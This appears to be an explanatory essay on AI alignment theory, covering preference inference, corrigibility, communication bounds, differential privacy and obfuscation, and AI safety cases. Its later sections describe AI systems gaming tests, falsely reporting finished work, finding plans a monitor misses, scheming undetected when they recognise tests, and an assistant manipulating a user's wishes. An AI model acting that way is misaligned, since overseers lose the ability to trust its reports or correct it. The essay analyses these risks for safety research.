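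Attackers might also overwrite the agent's objectives. Nayebi uses the halting problem to show that no procedure can tell, for every modified agent, whether it will ever violate corrigibility. Nayebi therefore proposes checking only a fixed number of steps, and claims that a quick randomized method can determine whether the chance of a violation in those steps is zero. This claim seems too strong as stated, because such a method would also solve 3-SAT quickly. An agent could assign random values to the variables of a 3-SAT formula and misbehave only if they satisfy every clause, so its chance of a violation would be zero exactly when the formula has no solution. Repeated trials can still show that violations are rare, which is useful. An owner who suspects tampering can also reinstall the original agent.

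The one-round design produces an agent that people can stop, but the agent has to ask permission for every action. That may be acceptable for a robot that performs a few risky operations a day. A programming agent may take thousands of small steps in an hour, and a person who has to approve each one will either slow it down greatly or start approving steps without reading them. An overseer who doesn't read the steps won't refuse harmful ones, so the proof that people benefit no longer applies. Developers could let the agent take low-risk steps without asking, but it would then have to judge which steps are low-risk, and the theorem doesn't cover that judgment.

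## Learning what people want from what they do or say

An agent needs to know what people want in order to judge which of its steps they would object to. Nobody can write all of that down, so researchers have tried to have AI systems learn it by watching people. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system starts with a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and learns to act in ways that score well. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with a person's behavior and looks for a reward function that explains it.

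To infer what people want from their behavior, a learner needs an assumption about how well they pursue it. The usual assumption is that people pick the best option except for random mistakes. But many human mistakes follow a pattern. For example, people underestimate how long a job will take far more often than they overestimate it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behavior alone isn't enough to work out both what a person wants and how that person goes wrong, even for a learner that prefers simple explanations.

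### Three explanations of a cigarette

Omar smokes a cigarette after lunch every day. Here are three possible explanations, and what a helpful assistant would do if it believed each one.

| What Omar wants | How he chooses | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| To smoke | Always does what he wants most | Buys him cigarettes |
| Not to smoke | Always does what he wants least | Hides his cigarettes |
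| Nothing at all | Smokes whatever his goals are | Anything, since he doesn't care |

Most people would prefer a fourth explanation. Omar enjoys smoking but cares more about his health, and he gives in because the pleasure is immediate and the illness is far off. An assistant that used this explanation would help him quit.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns any reward function into behavior. The pair fits the person if *p*(*R*) = *π*, where *π* is what the person does in every possible situation. They assume the learner already knows *π* completely, so it can't learn any more by watching. Even then, every reward function fits, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores *R* and always produces *π*.

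Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Doubling all of Omar's scores doesn't change which choices are best for him, so the learner doesn't need to know their scale. If he never passes a bakery, his behavior doesn't show whether he likes cake, but the learner can find out by watching him in more places. But this doesn't help the learner distinguish between the explanations in the table.

A learner that can't rule out any reward function can't limit the damage it may do. Suppose that, by Omar's true wishes, the best available plan scores 10, the worst scores 0, and the assistant's plan scores 6, which is 4 short of the best. If his wishes were exactly the opposite, the same plan would be 6 short. For any plan, the two shortfalls add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more. The assistant therefore always risks falling short by at least half as much as it could with the worst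 possible plan.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

The explanations in the table look contrived, and scientists normally prefer simpler explanations, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it.

Any full explanation of Omar contains his behavior, since one can run the planner on the reward function and see what he does. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behavior itself. Each explanation in the table adds only a line or two to that description:

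- Score 1 for whatever Omar does and 0 for anything else. The planner picks the highest score.
- Score −1 for whatever Omar does and 0 for anything else. The planner picks the lowest score.
- Score 0 for everything. The planner produces Omar's behavior regardless.

These are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be. The fourth explanation has to describe how Omar's judgment goes wrong, which can be intricate. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The usual way of turning simplicity into probability halves the probability for every extra bit, so if the fourth explanation were 100 bits longer than the others, the learner would consider it about 10³⁰ times less likely.

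Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer. Their evidence is that people disagree about what counts as irrational, both across and within cultures, and that the same person may answer differently at different times. This suggests that the sensible explanation contains information that isn't in the behavior.

But simplicity would fail even if the conjecture were false. If we reverse the fourth explanation twice, so that Omar wants the opposite of everything it lists and his planner pursues the opposite of whatever he wants, the two reversals cancel out. The new explanation predicts the same behavior and is barely longer, so simplicity gives a learner no good reason to choose between Omar's wishes and their opposites.

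The proof assumes a reasonable programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the right explanation is a single symbol, but they would have to know the explanation first.

Two explanations of Omar's behavior can make the same predictions and still imply that an assistant should do opposite things. This kind of ambiguity does no harm in physics. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post that builds on the theorem, points out that if two theories of gravity always make the same predictions, either will do.

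### Adding an assumption about people

People judge what others want all the time, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which didn't come from observation alone. The theorem doesn't apply to a learner that has some of these assumptions built in.

The Bradley–Terry formula, which companies use in preference training, assumes that people usually choose the better of two options. This excludes people who always do what they want least. But suppose smoking is worth 1 point less to Omar than not smoking, while his craving at lunchtime adds 3 points to its appeal. Smoking is then 2 points more appealing than not smoking at lunchtime, so under the formula he smokes on 88% of days. A learner that doesn't account for cravings infers that smoking is worth 2 points more to him than not smoking, and becomes more confident in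 this error as it observes more lunches.

A learner that allows for cravings can't tell how strong Omar's craving is from his lunchtime choices, because a value of −1 with a craving of 3 fits them just as well as a value of 2 with no craving. Suppose a colleague also asks Omar each morning whether to save him a cigarette, and he says yes on only 27% of days. If the designers assume his morning choices show what he wants, the formula gives the right value, −1. They could instead assume that Omar knows best at lunchtime and is only trying to look sensible in the morning. The data fit both assumptions, so the designers have to choose. In 2015 Owain Evans and colleagues built learners like this, which infer people's preferences together with particular biases, such as giving too much weight to the near future.

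*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) covers the common models of behavior a designer might choose. For each model, it describes exactly which reward functions the learner still can't tell apart, and how a real person can differ from the model without leading the learner to faulty conclusions.

A choice between tea and coffee illustrates both. Someone who never makes mistakes and always picks tea reveals only that they prefer tea. Someone who occasionally picks coffee by mistake also reveals roughly how strongly they prefer tea, because people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the learner misjudges how careful this person is, its scores are all off by the same factor but still in the right order. Omar's craving causes a more serious error because it reverses the order.

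### Asking people, or looking inside them

The assistant could also ask Omar, who would say that he wants to quit. But *π* already includes everything he would say, and someone who always does what he wants least would say the same. His answer helps only if the assistant assumes that people usually mean what they say. This is much safer than assuming that all their choices are wise, although people also say things to please whoever is asking.

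Language models have an advantage here because they learn from vast amounts of text in which people describe each other's wishes and weaknesses. A model can easily suggest that Omar would rather quit. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a developer who relies on the suggestion is assuming that such descriptions are mostly right.

Looking inside the brain would give us evidence beyond behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, a poker player with a very strong hand who calls Bob's bet. She may want to win the money and think, based on the cards, that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think, based on his confidence, that his hand is even better. If Alice were a program, we could read whether it estimates its chances of winning from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether it calls when those chances are high or when they are low.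 But that works only if a variable named "chance of winning" really represents the chance of winning, and the parts of a human brain don't have labels at all.

Evolutionary biology might also help, because some apparent biases may be sensible shortcuts for the conditions in which humans evolved. A learner could then treat people as rational for those conditions. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this would require people to be aiming, roughly, at reproductive success, and they aren't. A learner that assumed they were would wrongly treat using contraception, for instance, as a mistake.

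### Acting without a single answer

A designer can give the system several plausible reward functions instead of one, and have it avoid any action that is bad under any of them. An assistant that isn't sure whether Omar wants to quit smoking could tell him about a free clinic, but shouldn't buy his cigarettes or hide them. The designer still needs normative assumptions to keep the set small. If the set contained every reward function, every action would be terrible under some of them, including doing nothing.

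The system also has to avoid simply averaging over the set, because Armstrong and Mindermann show that an average can favor manipulation. Suppose the assistant could talk Omar into caring only about his score in a phone game, a wish it can satisfy completely. Judged by his present wishes, this would lower the quality of his life from 60 to 58 out of 100. But suppose the assistant sees a 10% chance that whatever he ends up wanting is what he really wants, even if he was talked into it. By that standard his life would rise to 100. The average is then 0.9 × 58 + 0.1 × 100 = 62.2, which is more than 60, so the assistant goes ahead. An assistant that avoided making his life worse, as judged by his present wishes, would leave him alone.

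### The least that people have to say

Even after people and an AI system have settled how to interpret each other, the system still has to find out what people think about many different things. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) proves lower bounds on how much they must communicate. Nayebi's agents always reach agreement if they exchange enough messages, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann's problem remains however much a learner observes.

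The setting has four numbers:

- *N* is the number of agents, counting both people and AI systems.
- *M* is the number of objectives, such as honesty or privacy. Each one scores every situation from 0 to 1.
- *ε* is the tolerance, the largest difference that still counts as agreement.
- *δ* is the acceptable probability of failure.

The agents start with different beliefs and information about the situation, and so expect different scores. They agree if, for each objective, any two of them expect scores within *ε* of each other with probability above 1 − *δ*. Nayebi proved that in the worst case they need at least a constant times

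*M* × *N*² × log(1/*ε*)

bits, even if they are honest, perfectly rational and able to compute anything instantly.

A case with one person, one AI system and one objective shows why. Suppose the person's objection to the system reading private messages has a strength between 0 and 1, and the system considers every value equally likely. It has to get within 0.05 of the true value with a probability of at least 90%. After three yes-or-no answers, the system can have at most 2³ = 8 different estimates. Each is close enough for a range of values 0.1 wide, so together they cover at most 80% of the possibilities, and the system needs a fourth answer. In general, the number of bits must be at least

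log₂((1 − *δ*) / 2*ε*),

which is the limit for each objective in Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, an earlier version of the paper. More reasoning power doesn't help, because the system is missing a fact about the person and can't deduce it from what it already knows. It could manage with fewer answers only if it started with a better idea of what this person was likely to think.

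The minimum here is about 3.2 bits per objective, so five objectives need at least 16 bits. A million objectives need about 3.2 million bits, which is less data than a typical phone photo. Conveying that much at ten useful bits a second would take a person about 88 hours, which is tedious but possible. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out learning a very long list of values.

Nayebi's conclusion that encoding "all human values" is intractable depends on much larger numbers of objectives, such as one for every possible situation. Three hundred yes-or-no facts can describe 2³⁰⁰ situations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But people's views about different situations are related. Someone who doesn't want the system to read letters from a doctor probably feels the same about letters from a lawyer, and a system that knows this can ask far fewer questions.

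The factor *N*² comes from adding up the minimum for every pair of agents. This may overstate what is necessary when a coordinator can collect everyone's answers and pass on a summary. A company also doesn't need its users to agree about everything, as long as the system knows what each user wants.

### Rare situations

Nayebi has a stronger limit for agents that start with different beliefs and reconcile them by a particular method, in which no single bit changes anyone's beliefs by more than a fixed factor. They need at least a constant times

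*M* × *N*² × (*Dν* + log(1/*ε*))

bits, where *D* is the number of possible situations and *ν* measures how far apart their initial beliefs are. Even a single objective can then be expensive if it depends on many details of the situation. Nayebi also gives a method that always reaches agreement, after at most a constant times *MN*²*D* + *M*³*N*⁷/(*ε*²*δ*²) messages.

Real agents have limited computing power, and Nayebi assumes that they learn about each other's beliefs by sampling. If a person and an AI system differ only about something that one of them expects once in a million cases, they may need about a million samples to notice. Nayebi concludes that reward hacking, in which a system scores well in ways its designers didn't intend, is "globally inevitable" when there are many possible situations. The proof shows only that some disagreements can go unnoticed. Whether a system exploits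 them depends on how it learns and what it looks for. Testers can set up rare situations instead of waiting for them, and Nayebi recommends focusing on those that matter most for safety.

In one of Nayebi's examples, two agents have limited computing power, the same initial beliefs and only one objective. Even with a tolerance of one half, one particular method could take them more steps than there are atoms in the universe. That figure is an upper limit for that method, so it doesn't show that every method is slow.

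### Whether a short list is enough

In a June 2026 talk, Nayebi argued that developers should avoid anything that is inefficient even for ideal agents. Nayebi therefore recommended agreeing on a few objectives instead of all human values. Nayebi's five ranked objectives for an agent that accepts correction are one example.

Agreement on a list of objectives doesn't guarantee that the system will do what people originally wanted. Nayebi's definition treats all agents alike, so a system can satisfy it by persuading people to adopt its view. The list may also leave something out. Suppose an AI system runs a town's water supply, and the safety requirement is that it never endangers anyone. The engineers agree with it on three objectives: keep the chlorine within legal limits, keep the reservoir above a certain level and keep the off switch working. To save electricity, the system lowers the pressure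 at night, which is consistent with all three objectives but stops the fire hydrants from working.

If the engineers added "don't endanger anyone" to the list, the number of objectives would rise only from three to four, but the new one depends on almost everything that happens in the town. A short list of broad objectives can therefore need more communication than a long list of narrow ones.

The off switch makes gaps in the list less dangerous. If firefighters notice the low pressure during a drill, the engineers can stop the system and add an objective about hydrants. A short list may be enough when people discover mistakes early and can undo them, but not if firefighters first notice the low pressure during a fire. Nayebi's list also includes avoiding irreversible effects, such as a house burning down. But every liter of water the town uses is also an irreversible effect, so the system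 needs to know what people want in order to tell which of these effects matter.

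## Replacing an impossible goal: privacy, program obfuscation and claims of AI safety

The engineers lost the fire hydrants when they replaced "never endanger anyone" with three objectives about water, but changing the goal can also go well. In data privacy and in program obfuscation, researchers proved that a natural goal was impossible, then found a weaker one that was still worth having.

### Terry Gross's height

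In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed the goal that a statistical database should reveal nothing about a person that people couldn't learn without it. Dwork's *Differential Privacy* (2006) presented a proof, by Dwork and Moni Naor, that no useful database can guarantee this.

Suppose Terry Gross, an American radio host, wants to keep her height secret. An attacker knows that she is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman, but he learns little from that alone. If someone then uses a database to publish average heights by nationality, the attacker can work out her height, even if she isn't in the database.

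The proof constructs a hint like this for any useful database. Suppose a hospital's database will answer three yes-or-no questions whose answers nobody can guess, and the answers are 101 (yes, no, yes). There are eight common blood groups, so three digits can also encode Gross's, say as 011. Someone who knows both strings writes a 1 where they differ and a 0 where they match, which gives the hint 110. The hint alone doesn't reveal the blood group, because any of the eight could have produced it. But anyone who also has the database's answers can flip the digits marked with a 1 and get 011.

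Slightly wrong answers don't prevent the attack, because the hint can include a code that corrects the errors. In *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, Dwork and Naor (2010) concede that their attacker is "arguably contrived" but conclude that the obstacle is "usefulness itself". Encryption can meet a similar goal because the intended reader has a key and the eavesdropper doesn't, but the intended reader of published statistics may also be the eavesdropper.

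### A promise about one person's data

Dwork's replacement, worked out with Frank McSherry, is differential privacy. It compares two databases, *D*₁ and *D*₂, that differ only in one person's data. A randomized method *K* of answering questions is *ε*-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible outputs,

Pr[*K*(*D*₁) is in *S*] ≤ e^*ε* × Pr[*K*(*D*₂) is in *S*].

If *ε* is 0.1, one person's data can make any result at most about 1.105 times as likely.

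For example, in an old survey technique, a researcher asks people whether they have ever cheated on their taxes. Each person secretly tosses a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A cheat then says "yes" with probability 3/4, and an honest taxpayer with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, so *ε* is ln 3, or about 1.1. If you thought there was a 10% chance that your neighbor cheats, hearing him say "yes" should raise your estimate only to 25%.

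The researcher can still estimate the share of people who cheat. If that share is *p*, the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + *p*/2. If 40% say "yes", her estimate of *p* is 30%.

When one organization holds everyone's true data, it can instead add random noise to each published count. The noise must be about 1/*ε* in size, so with *ε* = 0.1 a count will typically be off by about ten. That hardly matters for a count of 30,000 smokers, but it makes a count of twelve useless. Each additional count also weakens the privacy guarantee, because the values of *ε* add up.

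### What Mary and Bob don't get

*The Promise of Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2011) illustrates the limit of differential privacy with an example. A study finds that smoking causes cancer, and Mary's insurer raises her premiums because she smokes. Her premiums rise whether or not she took part in the study. Differential privacy protects her only from harm that results from her own participation.

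Dalenius's goal would have protected Mary from the finding too, but only by preventing the study from finding anything. Mary also benefits from the finding, since she learns that smoking is dangerous and joins a program to quit. If people think insurers shouldn't charge smokers more, they need a law about insurance, because adding noise to the data won't stop insurers from doing so.

Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala raised a harder problem in 2011. They argued that no method can offer both privacy and usefulness without assumptions about how the data arose, and that a person can leave traces in other people's records. Suppose Bob lives with four relatives, and a disease is so contagious that either all five have it or none do. With *ε* = 1, a given noisy count of cases at their address can be up to e⁵ (about 148) times as likely if the family is ill as if it is healthy. If Bob withdraws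 his record, the true count falls only from five to four, and an attacker can still tell that he is ill.

Dwork's reply about Mary also applies here, since Bob's own record isn't what exposes him. But it is less convincing, because the attacker has learned a private fact about one household and not a general fact about smoking. The definition does cover groups, with e^(*cε*) as the limit for *c* people. A designer can therefore protect households of five by dividing *ε* by five and accepting more noise, but must first recognize that households need protection.

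### How large is too large?

The definition doesn't set *ε*, and with a large enough value the promise means very little. Apple announced in 2016 that it would use differential privacy to collect data such as which emojis people type. *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (Tang, Korolova and colleagues, 2017) examined the code and found that each item had an *ε* of only 1 or 2. But the system allowed a total of 16 a day across four kinds of data, with no cap on the total over time. An *ε* of 16 lets one person's data make a result almost nine million times as likely.

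The tax survey shows why renewal matters. If your neighbor answers the same question on 21 days and flips the coins again each time, his most frequent answer is more than 99% likely to be the true one.

*Escalation of Commitment* (2024) quotes McSherry on a figure of 14 a day in one Apple application: "anything much bigger than one is not a very reassuring guarantee".

The US Census Bureau used differential privacy for the 2020 census. Its test releases in October 2019 and May 2020 had a total *ε* of 6, according to *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (2022). People who use census data complained about the noise, and the Bureau eventually announced an *ε* of 19.61 for the data that states use to draw voting districts. Taken at face value, that allows one person's record to change the probability of a given output by a factor of up to about 328 million.

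That figure made the protection look worse than it was. In *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*, Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who wants to know which of two possible records a person has, and who may wrongly choose the second record in 1% of cases. The announced figure would allow him to correctly choose the second record more than 99.9999% of the time. But the Bureau had converted that figure from a different kind of guarantee, which caps his success rate at about 70%. An ordinary *ε* of about 4.25 would give the same cap. An estimate based on the noise itself puts his best success rate at about 49%.

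Terada and colleagues rightly conclude that nobody should judge the census mainly by the 19.61. Still, this attacker would succeed only 1% of the time without the published data, so the promise was weak even when properly stated. The promise does cover the worst case, in which the attacker may already know everyone else's record, but not the few figures that the Bureau published without noise, such as state populations.

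### Four companies and five totals

The Bureau can't use this method again in new products, because the Department of Commerce banned adding noise to them in June 2026. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains that the Bureau will rely on "coarsening", such as rounding or grouping ages into ranges, and will withhold figures as a last resort. The Bureau argues that noise made people doubt the statistics and that accuracy comes first. It acknowledges that the permitted methods can leave less detail about small places and groups.

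The doubts have some basis. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson concedes that noise can produce absurd results for small places, such as a few dozen residents on Liberty Island.

But coarse figures can reveal exact ones. Dwork (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*, a post on Aaronson's blog written with six colleagues, describes a county with two towns, each with one brewery and one bottling company. To protect the four companies, the Bureau publishes only combined numbers of employees. With invented figures, they might be:

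| Group | Employees |
|---|---|
| Both companies in North Bend | 17 |
| Both companies in South Bend | 29 |
| Both breweries | 32 |
| Both bottling companies | 14 |
| Publicly owned companies (North Bend's brewery and South Bend's bottler) | 21 |

The breweries' 32 plus the public companies' 21, minus South Bend's 29, is 24. This counts North Bend's brewery twice, so it has 12 employees. Subtraction gives the other three numbers: 5 at North Bend's bottler, 20 at South Bend's brewery and 9 at South Bend's bottler.

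Each of the five totals looks harmless by itself, so an official who checked them one at a time would approve them all. Adding noise would have prevented the exact solution. Even a large *ε* limits what an attacker can learn from the results, whereas the order only specifies which methods the Bureau may use.

### Publishing a program without its secrets

Dwork and Naor noticed a resemblance between their theorem and one about obfuscation, which means scrambling a program so that people can run it without finding out how it works. In 2001 Boaz Barak and colleagues considered the natural goal: anyone who has the scrambled program should learn no more than someone who can only send it inputs and look at the outputs. They proved that some programs can't be scrambled in this way. Here is a simplified example, where the password and the reply are long random strings:

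```
guard(x):
    if x = password then return reply
    if x is a program and x(password) = reply then return secret
    otherwise return nothing
```

Someone who can only send inputs to *guard* would have to guess the password or the reply, which is practically impossible. But someone who has a copy can give *guard* its own text as input. *Guard* then runs the copy on the password, gets the right reply and returns the secret. This works even if the copy is scrambled, because a scrambled copy must still give the same outputs as the original.

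Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs have the same length and always give the same outputs, nobody should be able to tell which of them a scrambled program came from. For example, one program might compute (*x* + 1)² and the other *x*² + 2*x* + 1. This goal seemed almost useless because it doesn't guarantee that any particular secret stays hidden. If every program for a task reveals the secret, the scrambled one may too.

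For twelve years nobody knew how to achieve the weak goal. In 2013 Sanjam Garg and colleagues proposed a method, and Amit Sahai and Brent Waters showed that achieving it would provide much of what people had wanted from the strong one. One original hope, from 1976, was that you could publish a scrambled version of your encryption program so that strangers could send you secret messages.

Suppose Alice has a secret function that turns any tag into a mask. Her program picks a random seed of 128 binary digits and stretches it into a tag of 256 digits by a fixed formula. It then combines the message with the mask for that tag, and outputs the tag and the masked message. Alice can recompute the mask and remove it. She publishes a scrambled copy of the program, and has to be sure that nobody can extract the masks from it. The argument goes like this:

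1. Take one masked message and replace its tag with a truly random string of 256 digits, with the mask to match. If the stretching formula is good, nobody can tell the difference.
2. There are 2¹²⁸ seeds but 2²⁵⁶ possible tags, so the program almost certainly never produces this tag.
3. A version of the program with the mask for this tag cut out therefore gives the same outputs. Once both versions are scrambled (and padded to the same length), nobody can tell them apart.
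4. The version without the mask can't give it away, so Alice's program doesn't either.

Cryptographers broke several of the early methods. In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Sahai found one that is secure if certain well-studied problems are hard, but it is far too slow for practical use. Like every other method, it cannot protect *guard*. But few people need to publish a program that reveals its secret when given a copy of itself, while many need to receive secret messages.

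### Questions for a replacement goal

These cases suggest some questions to ask whenever someone replaces an impossible goal with a possible one.

- Does the new goal still serve the purpose? Differential privacy suits people who are deciding whether to answer a survey. It is no use to a smoker who hopes that insurers never find out about cancer.
- Does anyone say what was lost? Dwork and Naor write plainly that bad disclosures can still happen. Some vendors of weakly consistent databases were less frank with their customers.
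- Has "every case" become "the average case"? The formal promise of differential privacy covers every person, including the most unusual one. A certificate based on a finite set of tests covers only situations like those in the tests.
- Can an adversary, or the system itself, look for the exceptions? Anyone who knows some algebra can find out the size of the brewery.
- Who bears the risk that remains? A merchant who accepts bitcoin decides how long to wait and takes the loss if the payment disappears. People who fill in a census form don't get to choose *ε*.

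The questions about averages and exceptions belong together, because an average means little once something is looking for exceptions. Suppose an AI system causes a disaster in one action out of a million, and takes a million actions. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63%.

Real failures often aren't independent. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that the system has a flaw that makes every action fail. The average number of failures is the same as before, but there will almost certainly be none, and if the system does have the flaw, all million actions will fail.

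A system that searches is less safe than either calculation suggests. Suppose a monitor misses one harmful plan in a million, and the system scores higher on harmful plans that the monitor misses. If the system considers a million harmful plans before acting, it has a 63% chance of finding at least one that the monitor misses. It will then choose that plan for its score, and can reuse it for every later action. The one-in-a-million rate applies to plans picked at random, so it doesn't describe plans the system picks by score. This can happen without any intent to deceive, as long as the system keeps whatever scores well.

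### A bar that is low on purpose

Claims about AI safety also depend on the goal chosen. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped to identify the Löbian obstacle, openly lowered the goal. He would settle for an AI system that could carry out a task big enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one, with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He did not ask for a proof of alignment, a system that shares human values exactly, or certainty that nobody dies. He argued that developers were not on course to achieve even this lower goal.

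The theorems about checking every possible program aren't relevant to this goal, and Yudkowsky didn't rely on them. He thought alignment was possible in principle, and guessed that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could build a safe superintelligence in about six months. His reasons for pessimism were practical. Engineers normally learn from failures, but the first failure of a sufficiently powerful system might leave nobody to learn from it. They would have to train the system while it was too weak to be dangerous and hope that it still behaved well once it was powerful enough to do harm. They also couldn't wait indefinitely, because other developers would catch up within a couple of years.

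Lowering the bar like this strengthens a claim of difficulty, because if developers can't achieve even a 50% chance of avoiding a billion deaths, they can't achieve anything better. It would weaken a claim of success, so nobody should call a system safe because it met Yudkowsky's standard. He states the loss frankly, but everyone alive would bear it.

Yudkowsky's argument depends most on the premise that there will be only one try. If dangerous behavior appears first in weaker systems and does limited harm there, developers can learn from it as other engineers do. He expected many of the problems to appear only in systems that are already dangerous. No theorem settles this, and experience with today's systems can't, because the dispute is about stronger ones.

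### Safety cases built on proxies

Developers who can't prove that a system is safe may write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is low enough. Some plan to have AI agents do more and more of the research behind it. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that this could produce a convincing safety case for a dangerous system, even if none of the agents is trying to sabotage the work.

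In their account, the aim is to reliably estimate the probability that the next system isn't scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). Nobody can measure this directly, since that would require giving the system a chance to do serious harm and seeing whether it does. Researchers therefore measure proxies, such as the system's score on honesty tests or signals inside the network, and someone has to judge how much these reveal about scheming. People are often bad at such judgments, and there may be no safe way to find out when they are wrong.

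Training makes this harder. Suppose an agent's research contains 90 obvious errors, which reviewers catch, and 10 subtle ones, which they miss. If training penalizes every error that reviewers catch, the agent may stop making the obvious errors but keep making the subtle ones. Its work is then much better than before, but the reviewers will think it is perfect because they find nothing wrong. By removing only the errors that reviewers can see, training acts as a search for exceptions, even though no one intended it to.

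Combining the evidence is also risky. Suppose three tests each miss a scheming system 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all three miss it once in a thousand times. But suppose all three work only if the system can't tell it is being tested, and there is a 5% chance that it can. A scheming system then passes all three about 5% of the time, fifty times as often. Bowkis and colleagues warn that AI agents would make such shared weaknesses more common, because copies of one model have the same training and tend to make the same mistakes. Shared weaknesses can also be hard to spot in a large body of research.

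The paper presents an argument and doesn't measure how often safety cases go wrong. It cites developers' figures for bad behavior, which seems to get worse as tasks get harder. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29% of samples. Bowkis and colleagues accept that people can still catch many such errors fairly easily, but they worry about later systems and harder research. They suggest testing agents on finished research projects whose results the agents haven't seen, so that evaluators know the right answer.

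The questions can be applied to a safety case that Anthropic published in 2025 as practice for later ones. It concluded that there was a very low, but not completely negligible, risk that the company's models at the time would take harmful actions on their own that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave several reasons for this conclusion: tests had found no consistent dangerous goals in its model Claude Opus 4, the model wasn't good at hiding its reasoning, and the company monitored how its own staff used it. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the report and agreed with the conclusion, but not with all of the reasoning.

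The report did well on openness. It stated that some risk remained, and Anthropic published METR's criticisms along with it. It covered sabotage by the model but not misuse by people, which is reasonable as long as nobody cites it as proof of safety in general. But it called the risk "very low" without giving a number, so a reader can't calculate what that amounts to over a billion conversations. If something did go wrong, the harm could fall on people who had never used the model.

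The supports were also less independent than they look. A test that finds no dangerous goals is good evidence only if the model can't hide them, so if Anthropic was wrong about the model's ability to hide its reasoning, the tests of its goals are much weaker evidence too. Claude Opus 4's ability to hide its reasoning was probably weak enough. A safety case for a more capable model would need new evidence about this ability, and the model's clean record on earlier tests couldn't provide it.
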